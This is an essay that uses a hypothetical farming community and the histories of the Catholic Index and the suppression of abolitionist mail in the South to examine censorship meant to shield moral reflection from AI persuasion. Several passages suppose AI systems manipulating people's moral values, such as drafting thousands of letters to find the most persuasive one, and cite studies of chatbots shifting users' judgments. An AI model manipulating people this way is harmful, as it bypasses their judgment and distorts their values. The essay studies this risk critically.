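# Protective censorship in history as a warning for insulated moral reflection

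## Why someone would shield moral reflection from persuasion

Insulated moral reflection is thinking about what is right or valuable in a setting shielded from outside persuasion, especially by AI. Some people who study advanced AI propose it because they expect AI systems to become very good at changing minds. Churches and governments have also shut out arguments to protect people, and almost everyone now accepts some of those arguments, such as the case against slavery.

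Suppose a farming community of a few thousand people sets aside ten years to work out what it values. Its members distrust AI persuasion, so they install a filter that lets in weather reports, medical advice and old books but blocks anything that looks like an attempt to change their moral views. In the fourth year, a letter arrives. Its author argues that the way the community raises and slaughters pigs, which nobody there has ever questioned, is a grave wrong. The author describes the evidence that pigs feel pain, asks what difference between a pig and a dog could justify treating them so differently, and appeals to the members to stop. Nobody can find a false statement in the letter or tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Should the filter let the letter in?

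An AI system could have written ten thousand drafts and sent the one most likely to convert this community, in which case the letter's persuasiveness is poor evidence that it is right. But if it is right, the members are doing something terrible every week. They may never realize this in six more years of careful thought behind the filter, and the pigs will not tell them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, point out that a lot of past moral improvement came from disenfranchised groups who campaigned and built coalitions, and that some future victims will be unable to do this. One of their examples is digital beings whose makers train them to endorse their own situation, and a stranger's letter may be the only advocacy such victims have.

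People who want to insulate moral reflection worry that a view can win because it spreads well rather than because it is right. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) offers some evidence that the means already exist. People's moral judgments shifted after they talked to a chatbot, and the shift was still there 14 days later. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants to keep deliberation separate from the contest for money and power, and the discussion of his essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* includes the fear that people will pick up bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Others want time for reflection more than insulation. The philosopher William MacAskill's "long reflection" began in 2018 as a picture of perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, as Stefan Torges recounts in Forethought's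 *How long is the long reflection?* (2026).

The community's filter is a case of protective censorship, which means restricting access to arguments on the ground that they would harm people by persuading them. Much censorship has nothing to do with persuasion. A navy that classifies the position of its submarines, or a minister who suppresses a newspaper story about bribes out of self-interest, would object to readers learning the facts even if no one's convictions changed. A protective censor thinks the argument harms only the readers it persuades. Motives can be mixed, and the minister will probably claim that the story would destroy citizens' faith in their government, which is a protective ground whether or not the minister believes it.

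### What a guardian fears

Someone who restricts what others read to protect them may fear that an argument will lead them to do something dangerous, leave them with false beliefs, or make them lose their own values.

T. M. Scanlon's "Millian Principle", reproduced in a set of MIT OpenCourseWare class notes, is a standard statement of the first two fears in the philosophy of free speech. It lists two harms that cannot count towards justifying a legal restriction on expression. The first is that people come to have false beliefs. The second is that they do harmful things merely because the expression led them to think those things worth doing. A recipe for nerve gas is not covered, because it gives its reader an ability and not just a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* presents Scanlon's view as a limit on the state's reasons, under which the state must justify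 any decision in a way that respects citizens' autonomy. The list can be useful even to someone who rejects that limit, because outsiders can check for both harms.

If the letter about the pigs persuades three teenagers to set fire to a barn, anyone can see the harm, including people who agree with the letter. If a second letter convinces half the community that pork causes blindness, a doctor can determine whether it does. The guardian may still judge badly, for instance by overestimating the chance of a fire, but the community has some way of discovering the mistake.

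Loss of values is much harder to check. Suppose a woman reads the letter and stops eating pork. The autumn festival, which centres on a roast, used to mean a great deal to her and now disgusts her, though she has burned nothing and believes nothing that a doctor could correct. Her family thinks she has lost something, but she thinks she has finally noticed something. Each side judges the change by its current values, which are the values in dispute.

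Moral progress is an improvement in moral belief or practice, such as the rejection of slavery. It nearly always means that somebody loses a value. A planter's son who turns against slavery gives up his attachment to the way of life he grew up with, and his father will call the change corruption. A guardian who prevented every such loss would also have prevented the progress. But the guardian cannot simply allow every change, since many people change their values for the worse.

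Torges argues that telling people where a change would lead them works for facts but not for values. He separates "learning", which is coming to more accurate beliefs, from "becoming", which is changing what one values. In one of his examples, an AI system tells a person who wants revenge that, as a more whole person, he would see that the desire does not serve him. He still wants revenge, and only going through the experiences that lead to the new outlook would change him. Torges allows one narrow exception. Learning would be enough if there are moral facts and grasping them is overwhelmingly motivating in itself. Otherwise, knowing in advance where the change leads does not settle much. If the farmers were told that the letter would bring them to see their own farms as monstrous, most of them would take that as a reason to burn it.

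*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI chatbots can disempower their users, labels real conversations using a rubric for distorted value judgments. The rubric exempts "genuine moral learning", where the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values, even if her position changed. It seems right not to count a changed mind as a symptom by itself. But the exemption depends heavily on how the user feels, and a competent manipulator would make sure that she feels that way. The rubric also clears any user who explicitly keeps her original values despite the AI's input. That makes sense in a study of chatbots' influence, but it would be a bad rule for a filter, because it would treat never changing one's mind as healthy.

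### Means, rules and consent

If we cannot tell from the content of a change whether it is a loss, perhaps we can tell from how it came about. Torges argues that people will have to judge the influence of AI mentors and advisers by its means and by the quality of the relationship, because they cannot judge it by its outcome.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, while an argument gives reasons that the person can assess. A sender who sets out the evidence on pigs' pain is arguing, and one who works out which members are loneliest and tells each of them that her friends already despise her for eating pork is manipulating. Other cases are harder to classify, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds no agreed definition that covers them. Some philosophers describe manipulation as bypassing reason,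 others as trickery or pressure, and some doubt that any definition will fit. In one of the entry's examples, Irving wants Tonya to do X and not Y, so he makes her feel guilty for preferring Y. People ordinarily call that a guilt trip and count it as manipulation, but the entry suggests that if Y is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her at all. So whether the letter's author manipulates the farmers by making them feel guilty may depend on whether pig farming is wrong, which is the question the filter was supposed to leave to the farmers.

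A community could try to avoid this by writing rules that do not mention pigs. Manner rules restrict how people are persuaded, for example by banning deception, threats or hidden sponsorship, while conclusion rules restrict what people may be persuaded of. "Every letter must name whoever paid for it, and disclose any AI that helped to write it" is a manner rule, and it binds a defender of pig farming as tightly as a critic. "No letter may condemn our farms" is a conclusion rule. A reader can quickly test a rule by reversing a letter's conclusion, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the rule still gives the same result.

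Some rules pass that test as written but fail it in practice. The rule "no letter may cause distress" mentions no conclusion. But an unwelcome argument, one that the audience or its guardians would rather not hear because it condemns something they do or believe, will nearly always cause distress, while a letter praising the autumn festival will not. Selective enforcement can have the same effect, for example if the clerk who checks for hidden sponsors opens only the critics' mail.

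It also matters who decided on the shield. A woman who switches off her phone for a month to think about her life restricts only herself, while a council that intercepts everybody's post restricts other people. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that larger schemes can move from the first kind of shield towards the second. Their paper, *Liberalism Forever*, defends markets and democracy as the way to manage the far future and criticises the long reflection, in which society is supposed to work out its values before it does anything irreversible. They calculate that at 3 per cent growth a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. Growth on that scale brings radical change, so a society that wanted to spend 200 years preparing for such change would first have to block even modest growth. They wonder whether that would require bans on space colonization and AI development.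 People who would rather get on with their lives could not opt out of a reflection enforced in that way.

A shield can do harm even when people consent to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people with superintelligent advisers might still deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest, and pig farmers have all three at stake. People who choose a shield also tend to impose it on their children, who have not consented. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes people who fear manipulation by someone else's AI and therefore expose themselves and their children only to content that matches their ideology. In the extreme case, the result is completely isolated ideological groups or stable authoritarianism.

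Goldstein and Salib worry less about people who isolate themselves, because isolation is hard to sustain. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid truths that might corrupt him may die there, and his moral lineage may end with him. An evangelist who preaches to anyone who will listen spreads his view, but he also risks being converted by his listeners. They think this favours progress in the long run, provided that open exchange tends toward truth and not merely toward whatever spreads best. People who want a shield against AI persuasion doubt that it does. Isolation may also become easier to sustain, since AI systems could grow the hermit's food and guard his door.

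### Protection and entrenchment

A restriction is protection if it leaves people better able to judge arguments, including arguments against their present views. It is entrenchment if it keeps those views in place whether or not they are right. Both definitions depend on the restriction's effects, not on what the people who imposed it intended.

Two guardians who sincerely want to keep their neighbours safe might treat the same letter against pig farming very differently. One holds it for a week, finds out who paid for it, and passes it on with the studies its author relied on and a farmer's reply. The other burns it. A year later, the first guardian's neighbours can state the best case for and against their farms, though most of them may still eat pork. The second guardian's neighbours have never heard that there is a case against their farms, so the guardian has entrenched their views despite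 acting in good faith. An essay on John Stuart Mill in The Victorian Web likewise observes that people who wrongly suppress opinions are often sincere.

The second guardian would have burned the letter whether or not pig farming is acceptable, and so has entrenched those views even if it is. Letting every letter through does not always protect the members' reflection either. If ten thousand tailored letters arrived each day, the members might lose the ability to judge any of them, and limiting the number could help them think better.

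So the community needs to know how its filter affects its members' judgment. Those effects take years to appear, and the people best placed to notice them are behind the filter. Older restrictions have been around long enough for their effects to show. The Catholic Church's Index of Forbidden Books, the ban on abolitionist mail in the American South, twentieth-century rules on obscenity and propaganda, and the censorship of dissent in the Soviet bloc and China all had defenders who said the restrictions protected people. Could anyone living under those restrictions have told, without already knowing which arguments were right, whether they protected people's judgment or only preserved the guardians' existing views?

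## The Index of Forbidden Books, 1559–1966

The Index of Forbidden Books was a list of works that the Catholic Church forbade its members to print, sell, own or read. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman edition in 1559, the last edition came out in 1948, and the list lost its legal force in 1966. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) calls the Church's attempt to control publishing probably the biggest experiment in the history of censorship. The censorship lasted long enough for the Church to change its mind about some of the books.

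### Whom the Church meant to protect

The Index's stated purpose was the care of souls. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books*, an encyclopedia entry, says every lawful authority has the duty to "protect its subjects from the ravages of a pernicious press". The Church believed that a reader who accepted Martin Luther's account of salvation might lose his soul, which it considered worse than losing his life, and that his children might lose theirs too. Anyone who accepts that premise will find the case for a ban strong, much as few people would praise a government that left customers to decide for themselves whether to buy poisoned bread.

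But nobody could check whether Luther's readers had gone to hell, except by asking the theologians whose doctrine he disputed.

The Church was also protecting itself. According to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021), the papal commission that prepared the 1564 edition knew that its purpose went beyond keeping heresy from the faithful. Churchmen thought the social order of Christendom was at stake, along with the Church's spiritual, intellectual and political authority. They probably believed the Church needed this authority to save souls, and so saw no conflict between protecting it and protecting the faithful.

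Some of the Church's defenders objected to how bad books were written as well as to their conclusions. In his preface to the 1929 Index, Cardinal Rafael Merry del Val warned that such books often had a seductive style and used clever tricks to win over careless readers. Some of the books may have deserved this complaint, but the Index also banned heretical books that were dull and honest.

The ten rules published with the 1564 edition restricted some books according to who would read them, and they make it fairly clear that the Church thought ordinary laypeople and boys were most at risk. The commission believed experience had shown that letting everyone read the Bible in everyday languages did more harm than good. Rule four therefore required a layman to get written permission from his bishop or an inquisitor, who could consult the man's priest about whether reading it would strengthen his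 faith. Rule seven allowed adults to read indecent works by ancient pagans for their elegant style, but teachers could not read them to boys. Rule three let bishops give learned and pious men certain translations of the Old Testament by condemned scholars.

That is a sensible way to think about many dangers, but rule four gave the baker no obvious way to become a safer reader, short of training as a theologian. Even theologians were limited, because the Council of Trent had decided that the Latin Bible was enough for understanding scripture. The council, an assembly of bishops that met from 1545 to 1563 to answer the Protestants, saw little need to go back to the Greek and Hebrew, as the National Catholic Reporter explains.

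### Lists, licences and ink

The theologians of the University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544. Louvain followed in 1546 and Venice in 1549. Popes and princes had condemned individual authors before, but these lists were systematic. By 1556 the Paris list held more than 500 condemnations. Paul IV's Roman index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. Becker and colleagues report that more than half of these contained no passage against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the Catholic faith.

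A ban of that kind restricts who may be heard, so it is neither a manner rule nor a conclusion rule. A Lutheran's harmless book on plants could fall under it while an identical book by a Catholic would not. The compilers even banned some editions of Aristotle and Cicero because a Protestant reformer had written the preface. In 1582 the bishop of Vienna accepted books printed in Munich or Cologne and rejected those from Wittenberg. A censor with too much to read will naturally judge books by their source, but a censor who does this cannot discover that a heretic was right about something.

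Printers, booksellers and many scholars objected to the 1559 list, and the 1564 edition was milder. Its rules still banned everything by the founders of heresies, but let lesser heretics' books on non-religious subjects circulate once Catholic theologians had approved them. They also allowed expurgation, which meant correcting a mostly good book instead of banning it. In practice, this meant inking out the offending lines or pasting paper over them. Printers needed approval to print anything, booksellers had to keep a signed list of their stock, and heirs could not use inherited books until they had submitted a list of them. Anyone who read a heretic's book incurred excommunication. In Venice, officials inspected the customs house, shops and storehouses, fined booksellers who held banned books, and burned the books.

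From 1571 the Church had a permanent office for censoring books, the Congregation of the Index, which worked closely with the Roman Inquisition, according to The New York Review of Books. Jacques-Hyacinthe Serry, a professor at Padua, had several of his works on the Index even though he belonged to the Congregation. Another author, Bernardino Ciaffoni, was added to the Index 17 years after his death for insulting the Jesuits, which looks more like defending the order's reputation than caring for souls.

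The Church also granted reading licences. Bishops, inquisitors and officials in Rome could permit a trusted person to read particular banned books. Physicians and lawyers sought licences for useful works by Protestants, and theologians needed to read John Calvin in order to refute him. Licensing made the Index better than a system that destroyed every copy, because somebody inside the Church always knew the forbidden arguments and could, in principle, report that one of them was correct.

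The weakness was that the Church gave licences to people whose faith it trusted, who were the least likely to be persuaded by the books. A licensed reader who was persuaded anyway had good reason to keep quiet, because admitting it would suggest that he should never have had a licence. He also could not lend the book to a neighbour and ask what she thought.

The Church published the Index, a virtue that many later systems of censorship lack. Librarians in Oxford used it as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship. It also let Catholics in Rome find out which books were banned, even though they could not easily read them.

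### Copernicus and Beccaria

As the first shock of the Reformation passed, the Congregation widened its scope from heresy to claims about nature that conflicted with scripture or with the philosophy that theologians relied on. Atomism, the view that matter consists of indivisible particles, contradicted Aristotle, and the Church censored works by its supporters until at least the early eighteenth century. Jesuits also fought the idea that a line consists of infinitely small parts, an idea that helped lead to calculus. The historian Amir Alexander has argued that there would be no calculus if they had won. Blasutto and de la Croix think this is exaggerated because the mathematics was already too successful for philosophical objections to stop it.

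The best-known case is Nicolaus Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, in which he argued that the earth moves around the sun. Pope Clement VII heard about the idea in 1533 and liked it, and several senior clerics urged Copernicus to publish. The book appeared in 1543 and circulated for more than 70 years. Then, in March 1616, the Congregation declared the earth's motion false and contrary to scripture. It suspended the book pending correction, to keep the opinion from spreading further and damaging Catholic truth.

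The corrections to Copernicus's book came out in 1620 and changed about ten passages. They left almost all of the astronomy alone because the Church wanted the calculations, which helped with the calendar. Readers could still use the theory to predict where Mars would be, but the corrected book no longer stated that the theory was true. This was close to a pure conclusion rule, since an astronomer who asserted that the earth stood still did not have to correct anything.

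The Congregation was harsher with Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a friar who had argued that Catholics could accept a moving earth without giving up scripture. It banned his letter outright. Censors who mainly feared that astronomy would make people lose their faith might have welcomed his argument. The theologians sincerely thought he was twisting the Bible, but the ban left Catholics with fewer ways to discover that they did not have to choose between astronomy and faith.

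The Church took a long time to undo the decision. In 1758 it dropped its general ban on books teaching the earth's motion but kept Copernicus on the list. In 1820 a professor in Rome, Giuseppe Settele, could not get permission to print a textbook that treated the motion as a fact, and the dispute led the Holy Office, the renamed Inquisition, to permit such books. The 1835 edition of the Index was the first to omit Copernicus, though Blasutto and de la Croix give the date as 1846. Much of the evidence that settled the matter had come from Protestant countries, where Rome could not enforce its bans. If the bans had worked everywhere, the Church might have taken even longer to find its mistake.

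Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) is a better test for moral progress, because its subject was cruelty. Beccaria, a young nobleman from Milan, argued that if a court knows a man is guilty, it does not need to torture him for a confession, and if it does not know, it may be torturing an innocent man. He added that torture acquits strong criminals and convicts weak innocents. He also argued that the death penalty was neither necessary nor useful in ordinary times, since a long punishment deters better than a brief one.

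The Congregation of the Index banned Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* in 1766. Its members probably objected less to mercy than to his basing punishment on a social contract and harm to society, and to his separating crime from sin. Whatever their reasons, the ban forbade Catholics to read his case against torture while still allowing them to read arguments for it.

Despite the ban, a French translation and a commentary by Voltaire carried Beccaria's argument across Europe, and Tuscany, a Catholic state, abolished the death penalty in 1786. The pope's own government gave up torture in 1816 but continued executing people until 1870. The Index alone does not explain this, since many governments that had never banned Beccaria also kept the death penalty. Still, in 2018 Pope Francis changed the Church's catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible, so the Church now teaches Catholics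 a conclusion it once protected them from.

The Congregation did not ban every argument for moral reform. The church historian Hubert Wolf, who studied its files after the Vatican opened them in 1998, reported that it examined *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 antislavery novel, and did not ban it. If Wolf is right, Catholics in Rome were free to read a book that could get its owner into serious trouble in parts of the American South. The Congregation kept its decision secret, so outsiders could not have learned from it how the censors distinguished dangerous calls for reform from harmless ones.

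### Fewer forbidden authors in print

Until recently, historians had mostly anecdotal evidence of whether the lists worked. Becker and colleagues matched the 2,118 authors on sixteenth-century indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. Authors on the lists had written 13.5 per cent of the editions.

To measure the effect of a list, they compared authors before and after it. Take an author whom the Paris theologians condemned in 1544. Printers may have issued him less often afterwards, but perhaps readers were simply losing interest in old books. So the researchers also measured the change for authors who were not on the list, and subtracted it. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. In simplified form, the equation is:

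printed = β × (listed × after) + author effect + city effect + decade effect + controls

"Printed" records whether printers in a given city issued a given author in a given decade. The author effect accounts for some writers always selling better than others, and the city and decade effects account for differences between places and times. After these adjustments, β measures the extra change for listed authors once the list was out. The comparison covers authors with at least 25 editions and cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued the list.

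For Paris, β was −0.015. The chance that a city printed a listed author in a given decade had been 0.023, so it fell by about two-thirds relative to other authors. The paper's introduction puts the fall in printed books at more than two-thirds. A later draft, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert's *Freedom of the Press?* (2023), has the same β but a starting chance of 0.066, which makes the fall 23 per cent, though a footnote keeps the older figure. Both versions are working papers. The Paris list seems to have had a real effect, but its size is uncertain by a factor of almost three.

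There are good reasons to think the list caused the fall. In the decades before the Paris, Louvain and Venice lists, printers' treatment of the authors later listed was not diverging from their treatment of others. The fall after the Paris list was also larger within 250 kilometres of the city than further away, as one would expect if officials enforced it best near home. For most of the lists, compliance was stronger where more of the surrounding towns were named after saints, which the researchers use as a rough sign of piety. In Spain the list changed little, probably because the Inquisition had frightened printers long before the list appeared.

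The wider effects are less certain. Cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more notable people in the following decade. In the 2023 draft, 1 per cent more forbidden books was associated with about 0.04 per cent more notable people, and the link was strongest for academics. Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert conclude in *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), a plain summary of the research, that the Church suppressed dissent in some areas but lost creative people as a result. They may be right, but a tolerant city could also attract daring printers and thinkers without either group drawing the other.

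The evidence on city growth is weaker still. In the 2021 version, cities where forbidden books became a larger share of printing were bigger in 1600. A typical difference between cities in the change in that share corresponded to a difference in size of about 7.5 per cent. With the full set of controls, the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The printed formula also subtracts the later share from the earlier one, which would reverse the finding, though this is probably a slip. The result deserves little weight, and the 2023 draft omits the growth analysis.

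### Scholars who chose safer subjects

A count of banned books leaves out any books that the Index deterred people from writing. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician of the seventeenth century, gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it. He may have had reasons other than the Index, but Blasutto and de la Croix think that it led many talented Italians to move to safe subjects, and they try to estimate the resulting loss.

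They began with scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, divided into five 70-year periods. For each scholar, they counted the editions in today's library catalogues as a measure of quality and checked whether the Church had banned any of the person's work. Italy's median fell from 93 editions for scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while Britain's rose from 77 to 137.

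The best scholars were also the most likely to be censored. Among scholars active in 1400–1469, whose books the Church banned only later, the median censored scholar has about 30 times as many editions as the median scholar overall. By the last period the ratio was about six. The share of scholars with a banned work fell too, from 11 per cent in 1470–1539 to 5 per cent in 1680–1749. The Church may have become more lenient, or the most talented people may have stopped writing things it would want to ban.

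To separate these possibilities, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model of how ideas pass between generations. Each generation reads the previous one's books and builds on the best of them. Every author has two possible books, one compliant and one that the Church would call heretical, and a printer chooses between them based on quality and price. Censorship removes a fraction β of the non-compliant books (a different β from the one in the Paris comparison). The next generation then has fewer non-compliant books to learn from, so its own are worse, and more printers choose compliant ones.

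The model's equation comes down to a short rule about odds, meaning the non-compliant share divided by the compliant share:

next generation's odds = (1 − β) × (this generation's odds)²

Without censorship, a non-compliant share above one half grows and a share below one half shrinks. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the share was 52 per cent in 1470–1539, which gives odds of about 1.08. Squaring that gives 1.17, so the share would have kept growing without censorship. They put β at 18 per cent, so censorship multiplies the odds by 0.82, which brings them down to 0.96, below even. After that, the share would have kept shrinking even without censorship. By the last period it had fallen to 29 per cent, whereas with no censorship at all it would have risen to 62 per cent.

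The 18 per cent is the value that makes the model fit the records best, not a count of books that the censors removed. The model fits quite well, since 18 per cent of a 29 per cent share is about 5 per cent, which matches the share of scholars with a banned work in the last period.

Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, average log publications per Italian scholar would have been 43 per cent higher in 1680–1749. That rise, from 4.2 to 6.0, means roughly six times as many editions for a typical scholar, which would have put Italy about level with Britain. If Italian incomes had held steady instead of declining, the log figure would have been only 12 per cent higher. About half of the damage from censorship came from the loss of books that later scholars could have learned from, and the other half from talent moving into compliant work.

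These estimates come from a structural model, so they depend on the authors' assumptions about how scholars and printers behave. The dependence is strong here because the squaring in the rule creates a tipping point, and the estimated starting share lies just above it. Had the share been 49 per cent, the model would have predicted that non-compliant work would fade away even without censors. When the authors varied their assumptions, the 43 per cent estimate ranged from 27 to 59 per cent. They also tested the model on Britain and found a fairly good match, but they assumed that Britain had no censorship. England in fact licensed its printers for much of the period, under the kind of system that John Milton attacked in 1644.

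Editions are also a poor measure of moral progress. A canon lawyer who wrote 40 volumes on church property would count for far more than Beccaria, whose fame rests on one short book. We also cannot tell from the data how many people in Italy had doubts about torture but wrote about other subjects instead.

The direction of the effect is still believable, because authors have an obvious reason to avoid trouble, and the effect also appears in better-documented settings. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer's *Science under Threat?* (2026) found that after the government listed certain words as undesirable in 2025, economists at American universities that depend on federal science funding sharply cut their use of those words.

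The same thing could happen behind the farming community's filter. A member who privately doubts that pig farming is right, and knows the filter exists to keep such doubts out, may decide to write about crop rotation instead. The guardians would then see nobody questioning the farms, and might take this as a sign that the community's reflection was going well. An outsider could look up which books the Index had banned, but not which books Italians had decided not to write.

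### Why the Index ended

In 1832 Pope Gregory XVI was still attacking the "freedom to publish any writings whatsoever", according to Commonweal. By the twentieth century, the censors could read only a small fraction of what was published. Benedict XV closed the Congregation of the Index in 1917 and gave its work to the Holy Office, which published the last edition of the Index in 1948. The Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) then endorsed religious freedom and put more weight on individual conscience, and a legal ban on reading fitted badly with both.

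In December 1965 Paul VI reorganised the Holy Office and renamed it the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith. The following June it announced that the Index no longer had the force of church law. Catholics still had a moral duty to avoid books that endangered their faith, but the Church would advise them and trust their mature conscience to recognise such books. Four hundred years earlier, under rule four, a layman had needed a bishop's permission to read the Bible in his own language. The announcement did not identify which of the old condemnations were mistaken.

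The Catholic Herald's *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a review of Robin Vose's history of the Index, notes that the Church still disciplines theologians whose work it considers wrong, and that in theory they should seek permission before they publish. Vose thinks the Index has a worse reputation than it deserves, because all cultures censor. The reviewer replies that this avoids the question of why most Protestant cultures came to value free expression over orthodoxy. Protestant governments also controlled their presses, but outside Spain, states that ran their own censorship generally enforced it less thoroughly than Rome did. Authors in a divided Europe could often find a printer across the border.

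## How abolitionist mail was kept out of the American South, 1829–1861

By 1835 American abolitionists could publish almost anything in New York, though they risked mob attacks. Reaching readers in the slave states was harder. The obvious way was the United States mail, but for most of the next 26 years Southern postmasters stopped abolitionist mail, even though no federal law clearly required them to.

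The postmasters' defenders said antislavery writing would persuade enslaved people to rise up and kill their owners. This claim is much easier to verify than the Catholic Church's fear that souls would be lost.

### Walker, Turner and the state laws

David Walker, a free Black man who sold second-hand clothes in Boston, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* in September 1829. He told enslaved people that they had a right to free themselves, by force if necessary, and warned white Americans to repent if they wanted to avoid violence. Sailors carried copies into Southern ports. Police in Savannah found some that December, and within weeks Georgia's legislature made it a capital crime to circulate writing that incited revolt. North Carolina passed a similar law in 1830, with death for a second offence. Louisiana's law of the same year also covered writing that tended to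 produce "discontent" among free people of colour.

In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher in Southampton County, Virginia, led a revolt that killed about 55 white people. White militias and mobs then killed dozens of Black people, many of whom had taken no part in the revolt. Virginia's governor blamed the revolt on Walker's pamphlet and *The Liberator*, the newspaper that the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison had started in Boston that January. Turner spoke of visions from God, and nobody showed that he had read either publication.

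So the fear of revolt had a real basis, and a narrow law against urging people to take up arms would have covered Walker. But the Southern states passed broader laws. Their politicians used "incendiary publications", a term for writing that incited enslaved people to revolt, to describe nearly every kind of antislavery writing. One provision of Virginia's 1849 code was an almost pure conclusion rule. Without mentioning revolt, it punished any free person who maintained, in speech or writing, that owners had no right of property in their slaves.

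Several of these states also made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

### The summer of 1835

The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833, hoped to convert slaveholders by appealing to their consciences. Chaput and DeSimone write in *Thomas Wilson Dorr and the Politics of Slavery* that it set out in 1835 to mail 175,000 items to people in the Southern states. In a 2022 TIME extract from his history of the movement, J. D. Dickey gives the same figure for everything the society sent from New York in five weeks that summer, so some items may have gone outside the South. Volunteers looked up the names and addresses of politicians, ministers and businessmen. The society's secretary, Elizur Wright, had suggested the campaign partly because an angry reaction would bring publicity.

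The steamship *Columbia* delivered a load of abolitionist papers to Charleston, South Carolina, on 29 July. The historian Susan Wyly-Jones describes what followed in an extract reproduced in the Zinn Education Project's *Abolitionist Literature Removed from Post Office and Burned*. Angry recipients brought their copies back. A committee that included some of the city's richest men asked the postmaster, Alfred Huger, to surrender the rest. Huger owned slaves himself, but he thought a federal officer had to protect the mail. He refused to hand the papers over and promised only to hold them until he heard from Washington.

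That night a group called the Lynch Men forced open a post office window, left the ordinary mail, and took the sack in which Huger had put the abolitionist papers. The next evening they burned the papers along with effigies of three abolitionists. Wyly-Jones puts the crowd at nearly 2,000, about one in seven of the city's white residents, while Dickey puts it at 3,000. Dickey also says the burglars took all the mail they could and sorted it later, which is hard to reconcile with Huger having already set the sack apart. The city council defended the burning by saying that the papers "would be likely to produce incalculable evil".

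White Southerners held more than 150 protest meetings between August and December, in every slave state except Kentucky and Delaware. In South Carolina, a former governor and four other men formed a committee to search arriving steamships. Samuel Gouverneur, the postmaster of New York, agreed to stop sending abolitionist papers south until he had instructions, so censorship now began 600 miles from the intended readers.

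Huger and Gouverneur both wanted to know what Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, would say. Kendall answered Huger on 4 August, and a North Carolina newspaper, the Carolinian, soon printed the letter with approval in *Public Sentiment in the South*. Kendall admitted that he had no legal authority to exclude newspapers because of their character. He guessed that this was because nobody had thought it safe to give the head of an executive department a power over the press that he might abuse. But he would not order Huger to deliver the papers. Americans had an obligation to the laws, he wrote, "but a higher one to the communities in which we live". He argued that if people perverted the laws to destroy those communities, it was patriotic to disregard them.

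Kendall had not seen any of the papers. He relied on Huger's description of them as inflammatory and "insurrectionary in the highest degree", and told Huger that his justification would have to come from their contents. Kendall's "communities" also did not seem to include enslaved people, who made up more than half of South Carolina's population.

Kendall's letter of 22 August to Gouverneur survives in Kellogg's 1863 congressional report, *Postmaster General's Authority over Mailable Matter*. Kendall compared the abolitionists to counterfeiters and robbers who demand the use of the mail for their crimes. He argued that a postmaster who found a spy's letter in wartime would stop it, though no law gave him the power. Kendall called this advice for a sudden emergency and not a settled rule, but it became the rule for a generation. He also warned postmasters to deliver ordinary newspapers punctually.

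### Kendall, Jackson, Calhoun and Hall

When Congress met in December, it had to decide whether to turn Kendall's advice into law. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints long extracts from the four main documents.

In his own report, Kendall argued that on slavery the states were as independent of one another as foreign countries. In his view, the people of Massachusetts could discuss Georgia's institutions at home, but they had no right to carry on the discussion inside Georgia against Georgia's laws. He added that the Constitution required the federal government to protect states against domestic violence, so federal officers could not knowingly help to cause it. In this argument, Kendall considered only the sender and left out any Georgian who wanted to read an antislavery newspaper.

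In his annual message, President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to prohibit, "under severe penalties", the mailing to the South of incendiary publications "intended to instigate the slaves to insurrection". This wording was fairly narrow, but someone in the federal government would have had to decide which papers it covered.

In his committee's report of February 1836, John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and a leading defender of slavery, agreed with Jackson about the pamphlets but rejected his proposed law. Calhoun began with the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of the press. By 1836 almost everyone regarded the Sedition Act of 1798, which had punished certain attacks on the government, as unconstitutional. Calhoun argued that the same objection applied to any federal interference with the press, whatever the subject. Jackson's ban would stop papers from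 being circulated rather than printed, but Calhoun thought this made no difference because the purpose of publishing is to circulate.

Calhoun reasoned that if Congress could decide which papers were incendiary, it could also decide which were not. It could then order postmasters to deliver those papers in South Carolina, whatever the state's laws said, and punish anyone who resisted. A future Congress with an antislavery majority could use Jackson's law to deliver the very mail that Jackson wanted to keep out. Calhoun thought this would amount to giving Congress the power to abolish slavery.

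Calhoun concluded that each slave state had to decide for itself what was incendiary. The First Amendment at that time restrained only Congress, so a state could censor as far as its own constitution allowed. If a state had the right to protect its internal security, he argued, the federal government had to respect the state's laws and help enforce them. His bill would have fined and dismissed any postmaster who knowingly accepted for mailing a paper addressed to a place where state law forbade it.

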